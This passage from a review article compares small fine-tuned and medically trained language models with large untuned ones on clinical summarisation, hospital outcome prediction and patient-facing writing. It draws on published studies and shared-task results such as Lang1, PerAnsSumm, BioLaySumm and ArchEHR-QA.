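Lin and colleagues also report that the trained 8B model came first among 31 open models and variants, but the way they chose the test questions undermines that ranking. They ran 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on all their questions and put every question that at least nine of them answered correctly into the training set. The test set is the remainder, so at least five of the 13 models got each test question wrong. The low scores of those models, including the untuned Qwen3-8B, are therefore partly a result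 of the selection, and so may be some of the 8B model's gain.

Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between the questions a model got right before training and those it got right afterwards. This implies that the 8B model lost about two thirds of its earlier correct answers and gained slightly more new ones than it lost. On questions this hard, much of the success before and after may be luck. The model scored about the same as before on ordinary medical exam questions, so it had not lost its general medical knowledge.

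For 521 questions, three clinicians compared the explanations that the 8B model wrote before and after training, without knowing which was which. The explanation written after training was clearer in 64% of cases. It had fewer clinical errors in 49% and more in 22%. Training therefore improved clarity more reliably than clinical accuracy. This is as expected, because the reward model agreed with the clinicians on clarity every time both had a preference, but on clinical accuracy only 72% of the time.

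The most worrying cases are those where training turned a right answer into a wrong one. The new explanations contained more clinical errors, but the clinicians still rated them clearer and better organised than the correct explanations they replaced. Errors in a letter to a patient or a colleague are harder to catch when the explanation reads well.

Very little of the improvement carried over to writing notes. On short doctor-patient conversations from the collection that Ahmed and Sadeque used, psychiatric training raised the 8B model's ROUGE-1 only from 0.372 to 0.376. Ahmed and Sadeque's Llama 3 8B, tuned on that task, reached 0.457. The models and exact test sets differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a model learns to write notes mainly by training on notes. On 40 longer conversations, the psychiatric training raised the score more, from 0.442 to 0.482.

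### One study with all four cells

The fullest comparison of size and tuning concerns prediction rather than writing. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Lang1, a family of small models built at NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York. The researchers trained the models from scratch on 80 billion tokens of the hospital's own records and 627 billion tokens of web text, then tuned them to answer five multiple-choice questions about a patient from a doctor's note. The questions asked whether the patient would die in hospital, return within 30 days, stay long or have the insurance claim refused, and how heavy the patient's burden of chronic illness was.

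The score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. If a hospital discharges 100 patients and 11 return within 30 days, there are 11 × 89 = 979 ways to pair a patient who returned with one who didn't. AUROC is the share of those pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who returned. A model that guesses gets 50%, a perfect model gets 100%, and a model with 85% orders about 832 of the 979 pairs correctly.

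| Model | Parameters | Tuned on the tasks | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1 | 1B | No | About 50% or lower |
| Lang1 | 1B | Yes | 85.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | Yes | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | No | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671B | No | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama | 70B | Yes | 80.5% |

The tuned Lang1 beat a tuned model 70 times its size and an untuned one 671 times its size. Jiang and colleagues tested all of them on records from 2024, after the training data ended, so the models couldn't have seen the cases.

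Size still matters among the general models in the table. After tuning, the 70B model is 8.1 points ahead of the 1B Llama, and the tuned 1B Llama only ties with the untuned 671B model. Lang1 beats both because of its long training on the hospital's own notes, which is worth 12.8 points over a general model of the same size. Enlarging Lang1 to 7B brought only a small further gain. The training run for the 1B version cost about $180,000 at cloud prices, which Jiang and colleagues compare with an ordinary IT upgrade at a large health system.

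The large models are harder to compare, because the untuned and tuned ones are different models. Jiang and colleagues also tuned the 70B model with LoRA, to save memory, but adjusted every weight of the small ones. GPT-4o's score is probably too low, because the researchers couldn't see its probabilities and estimated them by asking it ten times and counting the answers.

Predicting a death was the exception among the five tasks. The untuned DeepSeek R1 scored 94.2% there, only 1.7 points below the tuned Lang1, against 60% to 71% on the other four. Jiang and colleagues suggest that medical articles and case reports on the web describe the signs of approaching death well. No article describes which claims a New York insurer will refuse. (Predicting a refusal is also a different job from writing the letter that contests it, which takes evidence and argument.)

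### When tuning wins

These results are easier to reconcile if we consider two gains separately: the gain from tuning a small model and the gain from using a larger model without tuning. The table shows both, in points, for the experiments that report all the necessary scores.

| Task | Gain from tuning the small model | Gain from size, untuned | Small tuned minus large untuned |
|---|---|---|---|
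| Linking tests to results, Italian | +25.6 | −0.8 | +26.4 |
| Marking the parts of an argument, Italian | +27.5 | +11.8 | +15.7 |
| Five hospital predictions (Lang1 and DeepSeek R1) | About +35 | About +22 | +12.7 |
| Condensing patients' questions | +1.5 | −0.6 | +2.1 |
| Discharge summaries (Mistral and Gemini, no examples) | +0.74 | +1.78 | −1.04 |
| Exam questions, Italian | +19.6 | +38.4 | −18.8 |

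A common explanation is that tuned small models outperform untuned large ones when the output is narrow, there are many training examples and the task follows local conventions.

Narrow output helps because every training example then covers the same few choices. At the cancer clinic, the model chose among four types of radiation. Its 7,500 training cases included about 4,800 patients who had photons, 2,400 who had protons, and about 75 for even the rarest type. An 1,800-word discharge summary contains hundreds of choices, most about facts specific to one patient.

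Many examples help because they repeat each pattern, so how often a pattern recurs matters more than the total number of examples. Five discharge summaries, split into sentences, contained enough headings to teach a model the labelling rule that GPT-3 failed to apply.

Local conventions give tuned small models an advantage that a larger model can't overcome through size alone. Annotators' habits, a clinic's preferred doses and an insurer's behaviour appear nowhere in a large model's training text, and four examples in a prompt show only a few of them. The small model learns them from the pairs it is tuned on.

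The counter-cases show that these conditions aren't equally important. The Italian exam questions had a very narrow output, a choice from a short list, but the small model still lost by 18.8 points because the right choice depended on medical facts it didn't have. In the Porto experiment, tuning on 20,357 examples added less than a point, because the output was long and much of its content was missing from the notes. On patients' questions, tuning on 1,000 examples added almost nothing, even though the output was only one sentence. The untuned models could already do the task, and the test questions came from a different source than the training pairs, so any local conventions the model had learned may not have applied.

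Local conventions seem to matter most. Tuning a small model is worthwhile when good answers follow a rule that appears repeatedly in the training pairs but not in the large model's prompt. The benefit also depends on the hospital continuing to use the model on the same kind of document. Ferrazzi's tuned model went from a 9.2-point lead to a 22.4-point deficit when the datasets changed, and a hospital that adopts a new letter template or merges with a neighbour could see a similar drop.

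One weakness of this explanation is that most of these experiments used automatic scores, which rise when a text matches house style, whether or not that style is useful. Predicting readmission avoids this problem because the patient either came back or didn't, and tuned models won there by a wide margin. For writing, only blinded clinicians, like those in *Clinical Text Summarization*, can tell useful conventions from mere phrasing.

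A patient note like Mr Smith's involves both kinds of demand. The hospital's pairs would teach a small model the format and what to include, but they would rarely explain why a patient on Symbicort should stop his beclomethasone inhaler, and an 8B model may lack that knowledge. The hospital could supply it by adding a short information sheet about each of the patient's medicines to the prompt, so that the model could copy the reason instead of having to recall it.

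## Whether general medical training makes up for size

A hospital with too few examples to tune a small model could instead download one already trained on medicine. The cleanest test of that training is to compare the medical model with the general model it came from. Both have the same number of parameters, so any difference in performance comes from the medical training. To make up for size, the training would have to raise the small model's performance to that of a larger one.

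### Early pairs

*Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023) compared Alpaca, a 7B general model, with Med-Alpaca, a version tuned on medical questions and answers. Both summarised clinical texts such as radiology reports and progress notes, with varying numbers of solved examples in the prompt. The extra training had made Med-Alpaca better at answering medical questions, but its summaries scored lower than Alpaca's in most of the set-ups. This suggests that medical training can make a model worse at summarising clinical texts, but the scores were automatic and Alpaca was weak even for 2023, so the result is thin evidence about today's models.

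Dada, Koraş and colleagues (2024), in *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?*, ran a much larger comparison, with 12 medical models and six tasks. In the three tasks with short inputs, the models judged whether a statement follows from a note, condensed a patient's question, and listed a patient's problems. In the three with long documents, they answered questions about whole records, gave plain-language answers to patients' questions about discharge summaries, and assigned diagnosis codes.

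Eleven of the 12 medical models did worse than their general versions on at least one task. That sounds damning, but a model could easily lose one task in six by chance. The averages over all six tasks are more informative:

| General model | Mean score | Change in its medical versions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 31.7 | BioMistral-DARE +2.8, Internist.ai +1.7, BioMistral +0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.7 | Med42 +0.6, Aloe −7.3, OpenBioLLM −14.4 |
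| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | Meditron3 −8.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 54.2 | OpenBioLLM −7.6, Med42 −11.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0 | Meditron3 −5.4 |

Two older Meditron models, built on Llama 2, could process only the short inputs and lost 7.1 points (7B) and 4.6 points (70B) on those tasks.

Llama 3 8B scored 10.5 points below Llama 3 70B, and the best medical version of the 8B model closed 0.6 points of that gap. Medical training helped the weak Mistral model a little, but Mistral's next general 7B release gained 11 points without medical training, averaging 42.7.

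On patients' questions about their discharge summaries, the task closest to a patient letter, Llama 3 8B scored 30.3 and the 70B model 33.3. The three medical 8B versions scored 30.4, 29.7 and 21.4. Size and medical training both made little difference, except that one medical version did clearly worse. The scoring was automatic, however.

Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, added multiple-choice questions on published cases from two medical journals. On 347 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM), the medical model OpenBioLLM-8B scored 30% and the general model Llama 3 8B scored 64.3%. The 70B versions scored almost the same, with 74.1% for OpenBioLLM and 74.6% for Llama 3. On 140 cases from the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA), the medical 70B model scored 66.4% and the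 general one 65%, a difference of two questions. Dorfner's study shares researchers and clinical tasks with Dada's, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other.

### Newer pairs

Both studies used models that are now old. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks built from real clinical text in nine languages, including extracting facts, assigning codes and summarising. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 medical models of under 10B parameters and their general versions on eight sets of exam-style questions and a new test, MR-Bench, based on 1,000 real hospital admissions. In MR-Bench, a model reads the patient's diagnoses, history and allergies, then chooses a missing medicine or the right procedures from eight options.

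| General and medical model | Test | General | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B and MedGemma 27B | BRIDGE | 39.9 | 40.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B and HuatuoGPT-o1 72B | BRIDGE | 41.6 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and UltraMedical 8B | BRIDGE | 29.0 | 20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and UltraMedical 8B | MR-Bench | 28.5 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | MR-Bench | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B | MR-Bench | 37.1 | 26.9 |

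On the exam-style questions, 12 of the 13 medical models beat their general versions on average, and the exception seems to have faulty weights. Results on the hospital decisions were much more mixed. MedGemma 4B, which had improved greatly on exams, did 27% worse than its general version. The models built on Llama 3 and 3.1 all improved, by 23% to 52%, which goes against the 2024 results.

The UltraMedical results may explain the conflict. The same medical training lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 8.8 points on BRIDGE and raised it by 12.4 on MR-Bench. MR-Bench uses multiple-choice questions, as does much medical training data, while BRIDGE asks for many kinds of output. Before this training, Llama 3.1 8B also often missed the answer format on the systematic-review questions, so some of its gain on MR-Bench may come from learning to answer in the required form.

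The starting model also matters. HuatuoGPT-o1's training raised Llama's score by 31% but Qwen's by only 1.5%, because Qwen was already much better. The untuned Qwen3-8B scored 43.6, higher than all 13 medical models, though MedS³-8B, a medical Llama, came within 0.3 points. GPT-5 scored 64.1.

Medical training didn't let a mid-sized model match a larger one. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested a range of models on 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients who had breast cancer screening or treatment. Llama 3.1 70B significantly outperformed both Gemma 3 27B and the medically trained MedGemma 27B. In psychiatry, *PsychBench* (2025) found no clear advantage for HuatuoGPT2 over Baichuan2, the general model it was built on.

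In *Measuring the practice of shared-decision making (OPTION12)*, Wit, Han and colleagues (2026) had five small models read Dutch transcripts of melanoma consultations and score how much doctors involved patients in decisions, using a 12-item form. The general Gemma 3 12B agreed best with human coders, with a correlation of 0.51. Both medical models invented content and failed to follow the instructions. The study isn't a paired test, although it is sometimes cited as further evidence.

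An earlier abstract from the project, *Measuring the practice and implementation of shared-decision making (OPTION12)*, names the medical models as Meditron and Medllama. The general models were Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, so the two groups may differ in age and size as well as in training. The abstract also gives Gemma's correlation as 0.83, but its pilot used only 11 interviews, which is too few to rank models with similar scores. The medical models' failure to follow instructions is a familiar problem, though.

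### Why medical training can make a model worse

A general model learns to follow instructions late in its training, and further training on medical text can overwrite that skill, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. In *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following*, Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured this in GatorTronLlama, an 8B Llama 3.1 model trained further on 282 billion tokens of medical articles, guidelines and hospital notes. It scored 69.0% on medical knowledge, about the same as Meta's ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 68.5%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit, GatorTronLlama scored 0.22 and the ordinary model scored 0.53.

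Forgetting may not explain all of that gap. GatorTronLlama's developers started from the base version of Llama 3.1, which Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions, so the model had less of that skill to lose.

In Dada and colleagues' tests, medical models fell furthest behind their general versions when they should have admitted that a record didn't contain the answer. Llama 3 8B admitted this 56% of the time, and its medical version, OpenBioLLM-8B, less than 2%. Med42-70B fell 79 points behind its general version on this test. Some medical models also made up diagnosis codes by counting upwards from the last one, or repeated the same words over and over. Such a loop usually continues until the length limit cuts the answer off. In a patient letter, failing to admit a gap is more dangerous than looping, because a reader can spot repeated text but not a made-up appointment.

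Wu and colleagues also blame narrow training data. Many medical models learn mainly from question-and-answer sets, which give them little practice with other tasks. Their best evidence comes from adding five solved examples to the prompt, which raised OpenBioLLM-8B's score from 14.2 to 33.1 and Meditron-70B's from 15.7 to 32.1, but the general DeepSeek-R1's only from 44.2 to 51.4. Five randomly chosen examples can't add much medical knowledge, so the medical models must already have had more than their zero-shot scores reflected. A hospital that uses one of these models should probably always include examples in the prompt.

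Another proposed cause is that small models have too little capacity to learn new material without losing old skills. Dorfner and colleagues suggest that the same medical data changes a 70B model's weights less than an 8B model's. Dada and colleagues' table gives this some support, since OpenBioLLM and Meditron3 both lost more at 8B than at 70B, but Med42 gained slightly at 8B and lost 11.4 points at 70B.

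Models from different developers differ in training as well as size, so comparing them can't settle whether medical training makes up for size. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* by giving eight Qwen models, from 0.5B to 8B, the same training on German medical web text. After training, the larger models closed more of their gap to the next size up, which fits the capacity explanation. But the 0.6B model made one of the two clearest gains in exam knowledge, so small models can still learn a good deal.

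The models' style also improved before their knowledge did. An LLM judge's preference for the adapted models' answers reached 90% of its total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens of training, while exam accuracy took 3.5 billion. The evidence for that difference is only suggestive (p = 0.06, from six models), but it fits the judge's separate scores, in which clarity and helpfulness levelled off early while factual accuracy kept rising until training ended. On 180 health conversations graded against doctors' criteria, only two of the eight models scored higher after training than before, so medical training can evidently make a model sound more like a doctor without making its answers much better.

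### What the developers of medical models answer

General medical training can improve a small model's medical knowledge. In an earlier study from the same German group, *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained two 7B models and a 24B one on 7.3 million German medical documents. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 59.1% to 64.9% on German medical questions, which closed a little under half of its gap with an untuned 24B Mistral, at 71.9%. The 24B model gained only 1.6 points from the same training, perhaps because it already knew more of the material.

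After adaptation, the Qwen model also won about 3.5 times as many head-to-head comparisons against the 24B model as it had before. This figure needs more caution because the judge was GPT-4.1-mini, and LLM judges tend to reward wordier answers, which the adapted models gave. Scores also depend on which model is the judge. When Ren and colleagues had two judges score the same answers, the score was 0.247 with GPT-4.1 and 0.420 with GPT-4.1-mini.

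Several developers now try to restore the lost instruction-following. The makers of *Doctor Sun* (2025), an 8B medical model, tuned it on about 300,000 medical examples and then on 250,000 more, of which 80% were general. A cheaper method is merging, which blends the weights of the medical model with those of a general model that follows instructions well:

merged weight = (1 − α) × medical weight + α × general weight

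With α at 0.4, each weight is 60% medical and 40% general. A variant called SLERP follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line, which better preserves the overall size of the weights. Lyu and colleagues made nine merged models in 40 minutes, whereas tuning GatorTronLlama on 409,593 medical instructions took more than 18 hours. One SLERP merge recovered 98% of the general Llama's IFEval score and kept slightly more medical knowledge. But merging can have side effects, and Doll and colleagues' merged German models sometimes mixed languages and wrote longer answers.

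Medical training might also help later, when a hospital tunes the model on its own task. Lyu and colleagues tested this on five kinds of clinical writing. Without task tuning, GatorTronLlama did worse than the ordinary Llama on four of the five. They then tuned all the models on the same examples. The scores below are out of 100 and average six automatic measures. The merged model is a SLERP blend with 40% weight on the general model.

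| Task, after task tuning | General Llama 3.1 8B | Medical GatorTronLlama | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a hospital stay | 27.1 | 26.4 | 29.5 |
| Full note from a consultation | 36.7 | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| Section of a note from a short conversation | 44.4 | 45.1 | 45.9 |
| List of the patient's problems | 33.1 | 33.1 | 35.6 |
| Conclusion of an X-ray report | 63.4 | 63.5 | 64.7 |

After task tuning, the general and medical models performed almost the same, so training on 282 billion tokens of medical text brought almost no advantage on its own. The merged model outperformed the general Llama on all five tasks, by 1.3 to 4.3 points. Task tuning added 4 to 44 points to the general model's scores, so the tuning examples mattered more than the choice of starting model. The comparison included no larger model, and no clinician read the output.

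NYU's Lang1 gained far more from medical training, but it predicted outcomes at the hospital whose notes it trained on. GatorTronLlama trained partly on Florida notes, and none of its five writing tests came from Florida. A hospital may therefore gain much less from a medical model trained elsewhere than from training one on its own records.

Merging could help most when there are few examples to tune on. On X-ray conclusions, the merged model tuned on 64 examples matched GatorTronLlama tuned on 256. A hospital department could realistically write 64 example patient letters by hand, but 256 would be much less feasible.

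## Competitions on medical summarisation and rewriting

A small model tuned by one research group can rarely be compared fairly with a large model prompted by another, because each group uses its own test cases and scores. Shared tasks allow a fairer comparison. In these competitions, the organisers publish training examples, keep the answers to a test set hidden and score every team's output with the same program.

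Hiding the test answers makes it hard to fit a system to the test, but teams can usually submit more than once and keep their best result. In PerAnsSumm 2025, 23 teams made 155 submissions, an average of nearly seven each. One team tried nine systems on the 50 test cases, so its best result was probably partly due to luck.

However, teams choose their own models, and their choices aren't random. A team may choose GPT-4o because it has an account and little time, or a 7B model because it has only one graphics card. Teams also differ in how carefully they write prompts, clean data and choose training settings. If the more careful teams happen to prefer small models, small models will look better than they are. Some organisers enter their own baselines, which are simple systems that give a rough idea of how a model performs without special effort.

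### PerAnsSumm 2025: sorting the advice on health forums

*Overview of the PerAnsSumm 2025 Shared Task on Perspective-aware Healthcare Answer Summarization* (Agarwal, Akhtar and Yadav, 2025) illustrates the task with a forum question from someone who had gallstones and didn't want surgery. One reply suggested a low-fat diet, another said the operation was no big deal, and a third asked whether the person had seen a specialist. Teams had to mark the passages that gave a cause, a suggestion, an experience, a question or a piece of information, and then write a short summary of each kind. A faithful summary repeats the forum users' claims even if they are wrong, so the task tests summarisation and rewriting much more than medical knowledge or argument.

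Teams had 2,236 discussions for training and 959 for checking their systems. The overall score averages how well a system finds the passages, how closely its summaries match the reference summaries ("relevance"), and how factually accurate its summaries are according to two checking programs ("factuality").

Jang, Li and Cohan (2025), in *YaleNLP @ PerAnsSumm 2025*, compared several ways of writing the summaries on 400 of the 959 discussions:

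| System | Mean of eight summary scores |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 0.4180 |
| Mixture of open models | 0.3688 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, zero-shot | 0.2786 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, tuned with QLoRA | 0.2518 |

None of these models is small. In the mixture, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B and two of Qwen2.5 72B each write a draft, another Llama checks the drafts, and one more Llama merges them. The mixture uses six model runs for each output but performs worse than one run of GPT-4o. Adding a layer to catch invented facts made the results worse, apparently because it corrected too much.

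The tuned model in the bottom row is the same 70B Llama as in the row above, so tuning it on the task made it worse. Even its ROUGE-1 fell, from 0.248 to 0.217, although tuning usually raises word overlap more easily than other measures. Jang and colleagues suspect that they had too little training data, and say they had no time to try other settings. The settings seem the more likely cause, because another team tuned a 7B model on the same discussions and got a ROUGE-1 of 0.452 on the hidden test.

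*WisPerMed @ PerAnsSumm 2025* (Pakull, Damm and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system, which used a very large model to find the passages and a small one for the other half of the task. DeepSeek-R1, with 671B parameters and no tuning, scored 0.598 at finding passages. A tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.392, while a tuned DeBERTa, an older model of 418 million parameters built for labelling text, scored 0.563.

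A copy of Mistral 7B sorted the replies by type before a tuned Mistral 7B wrote the summaries, so the model summarising experiences read only the replies that seemed to contain some. After one pass through the training data, this sorting raised relevance from 0.387 to 0.410 and factuality from 0.314 to 0.369. Pakull and colleagues also tuned 24B and 32B models to write the summaries, and both did much worse.

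Results from several teams on the 50 hidden discussions allow a wider comparison. The summary score here is the average of relevance and factuality, out of 100.

| Team and model writing the summaries | Preparation | Summary score |
|---|---|---|
| WisPerMed, Mistral 7B | Tuned | 38.7 |
| YaleNLP, GPT-4o | Zero-shot | 38.0 |
| AICOE, Gemini 2 Flash | Eight examples | 36.7 |
| DataHacks, Mistral 7B | Tuned | 35.8 |
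| AICOE, Gemma 2 9B | Tuned | 34.5 |
| WisPerMed, Mistral Small 24B | Tuned | 30.9 |
| WisPerMed, DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 32B | Tuned | 30.6 |
| LMU, Llama 8B | Tuned | 26.8 |

The best small tuned model scores 0.6 points higher than the best large untuned one, a difference too small to be meaningful with 50 discussions. Scores range over 12 points among the four teams that tuned a 7B to 9B model. Two of those teams tuned versions of the same Mistral 7B and finished 2.8 points apart.

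Results from large models varied just as much between teams. With examples in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.0 on the organisers' formula for finding passages when Pakull and colleagues used it, and 47.4 when Jang and colleagues did. The test discussions weren't the same, but GPT-4o scored about 60 on both sets, so the two sets were probably about equally hard.

R, Khan and Chopra (2025), in *AICOE at PerAnsSumm 2025*, found that their tuned Gemma 2 9B lost its lead on the competition's hidden test. On 300 practice discussions, it had a ROUGE-1 of 0.546, ahead of Gemini 2 Flash at 0.532 and GPT-4o at 0.491. On the hidden test, Gemma dropped to 0.358 and Gemini only to 0.413. R and colleagues point out that every hidden discussion included background from the person asking, while about two thirds of the training discussions had none. When they retuned Gemma on only the discussions with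 background, its overall score fell further, from 39.6 to 38.3, perhaps because so few examples were left. The organisers had also annotated the hidden discussions specially for the competition, so the annotators' habits may have changed too. Ferrazzi's small Italian model similarly lost its lead when the datasets changed.

A human annotator rated 15 summaries from each of the top five teams, from 1 to 5, on five qualities such as coherence and coverage. GPT-4o's summaries beat the winning Mistral's on all five, averaging 4.49 against 4.27. KHU_LDI, which did not publish a description of its system, had the highest average, 4.55. Fifteen summaries per team are very few, but GPT-4o's lead over Mistral is what one would expect if some of Mistral's points came from tuning it to match the references' style. The scoring also did not penalise systems for summarising something that wasn't there,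 and Pakull and colleagues admit that their system wrote all five kinds of summary for every discussion, including some useless ones.

Another entry, *LMU at PerAnsSumm 2025* (Agustoslu, 2025), used an untuned 70B Llama to pick out the evidence and a tuned 8B Llama to write from it. Factuality rose from 0.282 to 0.302, but relevance fell from 0.255 to 0.216.

### Lay summaries: BioLaySumm 2025

BioLaySumm comes closer to rewriting for patients. Teams turn biomedical research articles into summaries for the general public, training on 29,119 articles with lay summaries written by the articles' authors or by journal editors. In *Overview of the BioLaySumm 2025 Shared Task on Lay Summarization*, Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) score the summaries on relevance, readability and factuality, weighted equally. They also entered two baselines, ordinary 7B and 8B models tuned on the articles.

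| Place | System | ROUGE | Reading grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SUWMIT: Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 0.370 | 11.7 |
| 2 | Organisers: Llama 3 8B, tuned | 0.366 | 12.2 |
| 3 | Organisers: Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | 0.352 | 12.7 |
| 9 | CUTN_Bio: Llama 3 8B, prompted | 0.268 | 10.5 |
| 12 | 5cNLP: Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.333 | 16.1 |

The baselines are the most informative results because they depend little on each team's ingenuity. A small model with plain tuning beat every team but one. The winning team added a few refinements, such as specifying a target reading grade in the instructions and changing how the model chooses words to keep it closer to the facts.

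The 5cNLP entry is weak evidence against large models. Its word overlap was almost the same as the fourth-placed team's, but its summaries needed about 16 years of schooling to read, roughly a university degree. Summaries from the prompted 8B model in ninth place needed about ten and a half years. A better prompt might have lowered the 70B model's reading grade a lot, but nobody entered that version. The measures also conflict. The team MetinOzu had by far the best factuality scores but one of the worst reading grades, at 16.5.

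In a second contest, teams rewrote X-ray reports in everyday language. The Australian e-Health Research Centre won with a T5 model of 700 million parameters, which beat the team's 3B Llama on nine of ten measures. In the track with the most data, the T5 model's ROUGE was 0.629, compared with 0.537 for the organisers' tuned Qwen2.5 7B and 0.555 for 5cNLP's prompted system. The organisers had produced the plain versions of nearly 200,000 reports by a single method, so the wording was probably very regular, and a small model can learn regular wording well.

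### Discharge summaries and case reports

The same Australian centre had reached a similar result a year earlier in Discharge Me! 2024. Teams used the rest of the hospital record to write two sections of a discharge summary, the brief hospital course and the instructions for the patient, which makes this the competition whose task is closest to Mr Smith's letter.

*e-Health CSIRO at "Discharge Me!" 2024* compared larger models tuned with LoRA against small encoder-decoder models, which read the whole input with one part and write the output with another. This design was standard for summarisation before GPT-style models. The small models did as well as the larger ones or slightly better, though this may be partly because the larger ones had only LoRA tuning. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, and because all the models were tuned, it can't show how an untuned frontier model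 would have done.

The MultiClinSum competition covers clinical case reports, in which doctors describe an unusual patient for other doctors. A Portuguese entry in 2025 tuned MedGemma, which Google had already adapted for medicine, on the task. Its result therefore reflects medical training, task tuning and size together, and no single entry can separate their effects. The organisers extended the competition to 15 languages for 2026, according to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *MultiClinSum-2 Shared Task*.

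### ArchEHR-QA: answering patients from their own records

Of these competitions, ArchEHR-QA requires the widest mix of skills. A system gets a patient's question, a clinician's shorter version of it and an extract from the patient's hospital notes. It must write an answer of about 75 words and cite the sentences that support it.

*Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) gives the example of a patient with sludge in the bile duct who asks why medicine couldn't flush it out. The doctors had recommended ERCP, a procedure that reaches the duct with a tube passed down the throat. The clinician answered that the duct was blocked and needed a stent to drain it. One system answered that medicine alone might not have cleared the blockage. It added that an antibiotic hadn't been enough to flush the sludge out, citing a sentence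 that the annotators had marked as irrelevant. The argument is plausible, but the evidence is wrong because the antibiotic was given to treat an infection.

Teams had only 20 worked cases for developing their systems and were tested on 100. Of the 24 teams that described their systems, 14 used company models and six tuned a model. The leading teams relied on prompting. LAMAR, which came first with 46.9 out of 100, had one model write artificial examples and put them in another model's prompt. FK, which came second with 46.6, used existing models largely unchanged. Soni and colleagues' baseline, an untuned Llama 3.3 70B with no examples, scored 38.1 and beat nine of the 24 teams. WisPerMed, which won PerAnsSumm, came 23rd.

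Those are the final scores, and an earlier set had a different winner. Soni and colleagues first compared the answers with the questions and the key sentences from the notes, and DMIS Lab won with 53.7. After they finished checking which sentences mattered, they compared the same answers with ones that clinicians had written, and DMIS Lab fell to 19th place with 34.1. Its choice of evidence still scored fairly well, but its relevance score dropped from 48.8 to 15.4, probably because its answers stayed close to the wording of the notes. A patient would be better served by something like the clinicians' answers, so the later ranking is more trustworthy.

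*Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes the four parts of the 2026 competition. Systems shorten the patient's question to 15 words or fewer, pick the smallest set of sentences that answers it, write the answer, and match each sentence of a clinician's answer to its evidence. Scoring each part separately makes it easier to see where a small model fails. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) reports that there were again 20 development cases and only 47 test cases for answer writing. Small differences between teams will therefore mean little.

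The entries range widely in model size. *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes a multi-step pipeline built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a proprietary model of undisclosed size. *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) compares open and proprietary models using prompting alone, and reports that performance varied greatly between parts of the competition. Yurt, Karl and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Grounded EHR QA on a Single Notebook*, ran all four parts on one laptop.

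### Large untuned against small tuned

The table compares the best large untuned system with the best small tuned one, among systems whose teams disclosed their models and methods. Scores in different rows are on different scales.

| Competition and task | Training examples | Best large untuned system | Best small tuned system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLaySumm 2025, X-ray reports (ROUGE) | About 195,000 | Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1: 0.555 | T5 700M: 0.629 | Small ahead by 0.074 |
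| BioLaySumm 2025, articles (ROUGE) | About 29,000 | Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1: 0.333 | Llama 3.1 8B: 0.370 | Small ahead by 0.037 |
| PerAnsSumm 2025, summaries | 2,236 | GPT-4o: 38.0 | Mistral 7B: 38.7 | Small ahead by 0.6 |
| PerAnsSumm 2025, finding passages | 2,236 | o1 and Gemini 2 Flash: 60.5 | BERT-large and RoBERTa-large: 60.3 | Large ahead by 0.2 |
| ArchEHR-QA 2025, answers from records | 20 | LAMAR, size undisclosed: 46.9 | None in the top three | No direct comparison |
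| Discharge Me! 2024, two sections | Many thousands | None in the CSIRO comparison | Encoder-decoder models | Level with larger tuned models, or slightly ahead |

The small tuned models rank higher in competitions with more training examples. They are clearly ahead with tens of thousands of examples, level with about 2,000, and missing from the top places with 20. The tasks differ too, since X-ray reports are short and regular while patients can ask about anything. Word-overlap scores also favour tuned models, and in PerAnsSumm, the only competition with a human check, reviewers preferred GPT-4o to the tuned Mistral.

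A hospital that wants a model to write patient letters and has a few dozen examples is in much the same position as the ArchEHR-QA teams. It would probably get better results by putting those examples in the prompt of the strongest model it is allowed to use than by fine-tuning a small model on them.

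## Blinded comparisons judged by clinicians

A hospital with a few dozen examples can put them in a strong model's prompt or use them to tune a small model. Van Veen and colleagues tried both methods in 2023. Physicians then compared the best system's summaries with ones written by medical experts, without knowing which were which. Blinding removes open prejudice for or against AI, although a reader may still recognise a model's style.

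### GPT-4 with examples, 2023

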